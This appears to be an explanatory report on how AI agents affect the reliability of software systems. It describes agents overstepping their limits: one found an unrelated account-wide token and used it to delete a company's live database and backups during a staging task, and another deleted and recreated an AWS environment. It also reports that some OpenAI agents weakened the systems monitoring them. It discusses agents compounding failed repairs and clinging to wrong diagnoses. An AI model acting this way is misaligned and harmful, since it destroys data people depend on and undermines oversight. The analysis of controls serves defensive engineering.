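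Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to the others. Agents in teams were less likely than single agents to test the finished software or to try to fix the harm they found. Across the models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams on the sepsis task. After the researchers accounted for whether anyone had tested the software, found harm and tried to fix it, the difference fell to 4 points. These steps accounted for much less of the difference on the news task.

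Mutual review and a group chat did not reliably close the gap. The most reliable remedy combined a written safety specification with one agent responsible for the whole system and able to change any file. All the models were from Anthropic, so other companies' models may respond differently. By analogy, if a cloud company assigned one agent to each service, every agent might keep to its own service while a failure developed between services.

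A company can appoint a lead for its own agents but not for everyone else's. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) warn of failures between different organizations' agents that no single organization's controls can address. Ordinary software already has this problem, as GitHub found in August 2026.

### Better context, new mistakes

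An agent can best guard against false information by consulting sources that nobody wrote into a rule. Anthropic's *Claude on call* describes an evening when about 44 tests on a new service were not running. An engineer asked Claude about it, and Claude found that the tests had disappeared when someone turned on a feature that morning. An alarm that counts failed tests could easily miss tests that never start. However, this is a vendor's own example, and a person had already noticed the problem.

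The servers experiment was more controlled. The status report listed server A at zero capacity, but the figure was two rounds old. Under two sets of instructions that did not mention that A might recover, agents never tried A in 1,152 decisions. When the instructions included 69 more words explaining how A could recover, 1 percent of Haiku agents tried A with a compact report, and 99 percent did with an expanded report that labelled the data as delayed and gave each server its own timestamp.

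Both reports contained the same capacity figures, but the layout alone changed the agents' response almost completely. An engineer who reformats a dashboard could therefore change an agent's gain without modifying the agent.

Agents also act on outdated information when they act before reading new messages. In another part of *Worse Together*, agents arranged a group order or booking for which one person had made a special request. The agent that placed the order had almost always been sent the request, but the message had reached its working context in only 47 to 67 percent of cases. Teams honoured the request much more often when the message had reached that agent's context.

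Paliskara and colleagues reran failed attempts with a check that blocked the order until the agent had read its messages. Opus 5 teams honoured the request in 73 percent of the reruns, compared with 46 percent without the check. The flaw resembles the race condition that brought down DynamoDB, where an Enactor acted on outdated information, and both have ordinary fixes.

### The database deletion of April 2026

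On 24 April 2026, the date given by the AI Incident Database, a programming agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car-rental businesses to manage bookings and vehicles. The agent also deleted the backups stored with the database. It was working on a task in a staging environment, a copy of a system used for testing. In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, identified the agent as the programming tool Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6.

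PocketOS rented its database from Railway, a cloud provider. Railway's *Undoable volume deletes* (2026) explains that the agent had found a long-lived access token on a developer's machine, and that the token was valid for the whole account. According to Crane, PocketOS had created the token to manage domain names.

Railway's website let customers undo a deletion for 48 hours, but deletions requested by software took effect immediately. *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a thread on Railway's support forum, concerns another customer who had lost a database volume eleven days earlier. A Railway employee replied that the documentation described such deletions as permanent. After the PocketOS incident, Railway extended the 48-hour period to requests from software. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* reports that PocketOS got its data back.

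The agent made an error, since nothing about a staging task required it to delete live data. But the size of the loss depended on people's decisions about tokens, backups and deletion. A token limited to managing domain names would have stopped the agent whatever its reasoning, and a delay before deletion would have made the mistake reversible. The written confession in Crane's title is weak evidence of why the agent acted, because a language model composes such an explanation afterwards.

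The Financial Times reported in February 2026, citing unnamed employees, that Amazon's programming agent Kiro had caused a 13-hour interruption at AWS in December 2025 by deleting and recreating an environment. Amazon blamed user error rather than the agent, saying that access controls had given an engineer's role too many permissions and that any tool or manual action could have had the same effect. The company said the interruption affected only a service for tracking cloud costs, in one region. It nevertheless introduced mandatory peer review for access to live systems.

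These two accounts are compatible. Excessive permissions made the deletion possible, and if the newspaper's sources are right, the agent chose to delete the environment. Amazon is right that another tool with those permissions could have done the same, but an ordinary script would have done so only if somebody had written that step into it.

Agents are not behind every recent failure, however. The outages of November 2026 came from faulty patches and capacity problems, not from rogue agents.

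### Agents as first responders

Self-sustaining recovery is the mechanism with the least direct evidence from agents. In SREGym's retry storm, agents almost always missed the resource constraint that made the retries so harmful. This suggests that they might choose an ineffective repair, but it does not show that they would keep the failure going.

AI agents could keep a system overloaded after a fault has ended just by investigating it, even if they change nothing. Suppose a database can answer 1,000 queries a second and customers send 700. Each open alert starts an agent that sends five queries a second until the alert clears. With ten alerts, the total is 750. If a brief fault opens 80 alerts, the total rises to 1,100 and overloads the database. The alerts then stay open because the database is slow, so the agents keep querying it after the fault has ended. Allowing at most 50 agents at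 a time would hold the total to 950 and break the loop, but 30 of the 80 alerts would have to wait.

The risk would grow if companies followed the advice in *On-Call Is Now Theatre* (Tane, 2026). Tane argues that companies set few alerts because each one may wake an engineer. An agent doesn't need sleep, so it could run thousands of checks, investigate small irregularities before they become outages, and call a person only for problems it cannot solve. Tane is building a product to do this, but the argument about attention is sound and agrees with Bainbridge's.

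More checks also give agents more chances to make unnecessary repairs. If agents ran 10,000 checks a day and wrongly changed a healthy system after one in every 1,000, they would make ten unnecessary changes a day.

Hochstein (2026) replied to Tane within days in *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming*. Hochstein expects some teams to adopt the idea and agents to resolve many incidents. Eventually, though, Hochstein predicts that agents will meet a problem they can't handle and make it worse by trying to repair it. People will join only after several failed repairs, and will then have to understand both the original problem and everything the agents have changed since. They may even have to fight agents that keep repeating the repair.

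Hochstein predicts that agents could pile up failed repairs unnoticed, but does not report an actual incident. The prediction assumes that agents can change live systems without approval. Tane wants an investigation to end in a proposed code change that a person accepts or rejects, although Tane's diagram also allows automatic fixes. If a person had to approve every change, failed repairs could not pile up unnoticed, but an engineer would still have to be available at night.

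Where agents do act alone, the dispute is about whether they can tell when to stop. Tane's plan requires an agent to recognize that a problem is beyond it. The SREGym results give some support to Hochstein's doubt, because agents often kept to a wrong first diagnosis, and an agent that is confident in a wrong diagnosis has no reason to call a person for help.

Tane also proposes a low-risk trial that would produce useful evidence. For two weeks, a team has an agent with read-only access investigate the noisiest alert before any engineer looks at it. The team then counts how often the engineers reached a conclusion that the agent had missed. This would measure how well the agent diagnoses problems, but not the quality of its repairs, which is Hochstein's concern.

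### Actions that nobody listed

An ordinary controller can do great damage, but only with the actions its designers gave it. An autoscaler may remove every server, but it will not search a developer's machine for a password. The agent at PocketOS combined a token from outside its task with a command its task did not require, and no designer had listed that combination among its actions.

Eslami and Yu describe this difference as five levels of authority. A controller at the lowest level follows a fixed rule. At higher levels, it adjusts its own settings, chooses between the strategies and tools it is given, and rearranges how they work together. At the highest level, it revises its goals. Most controllers in earlier outages are near the bottom of this scale, while an agent that writes its own commands is much closer to the top.

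The added freedom also makes agents useful. Hochstein cites Ashby's law, a principle from cybernetics that a controller needs responses as varied as the situations it has to handle. But such a complex controller is harder to predict, and Hochstein expects this to get worse as models improve. In October 2026, OpenAI reported that some of its agents had weakened the systems that monitored them.

Some methods of analysis are therefore less useful for agents. A tool like Kivi requires a list of every action a controller can take, and nobody can write one for an agent with a command line and an unknown set of credentials. Engineers can more easily limit the effects of an agent's actions. Railway's 48-hour delay applies to any volume deletion, whether a person, a script or an agent requests it, and it works even if nobody predicted the reason for the request.
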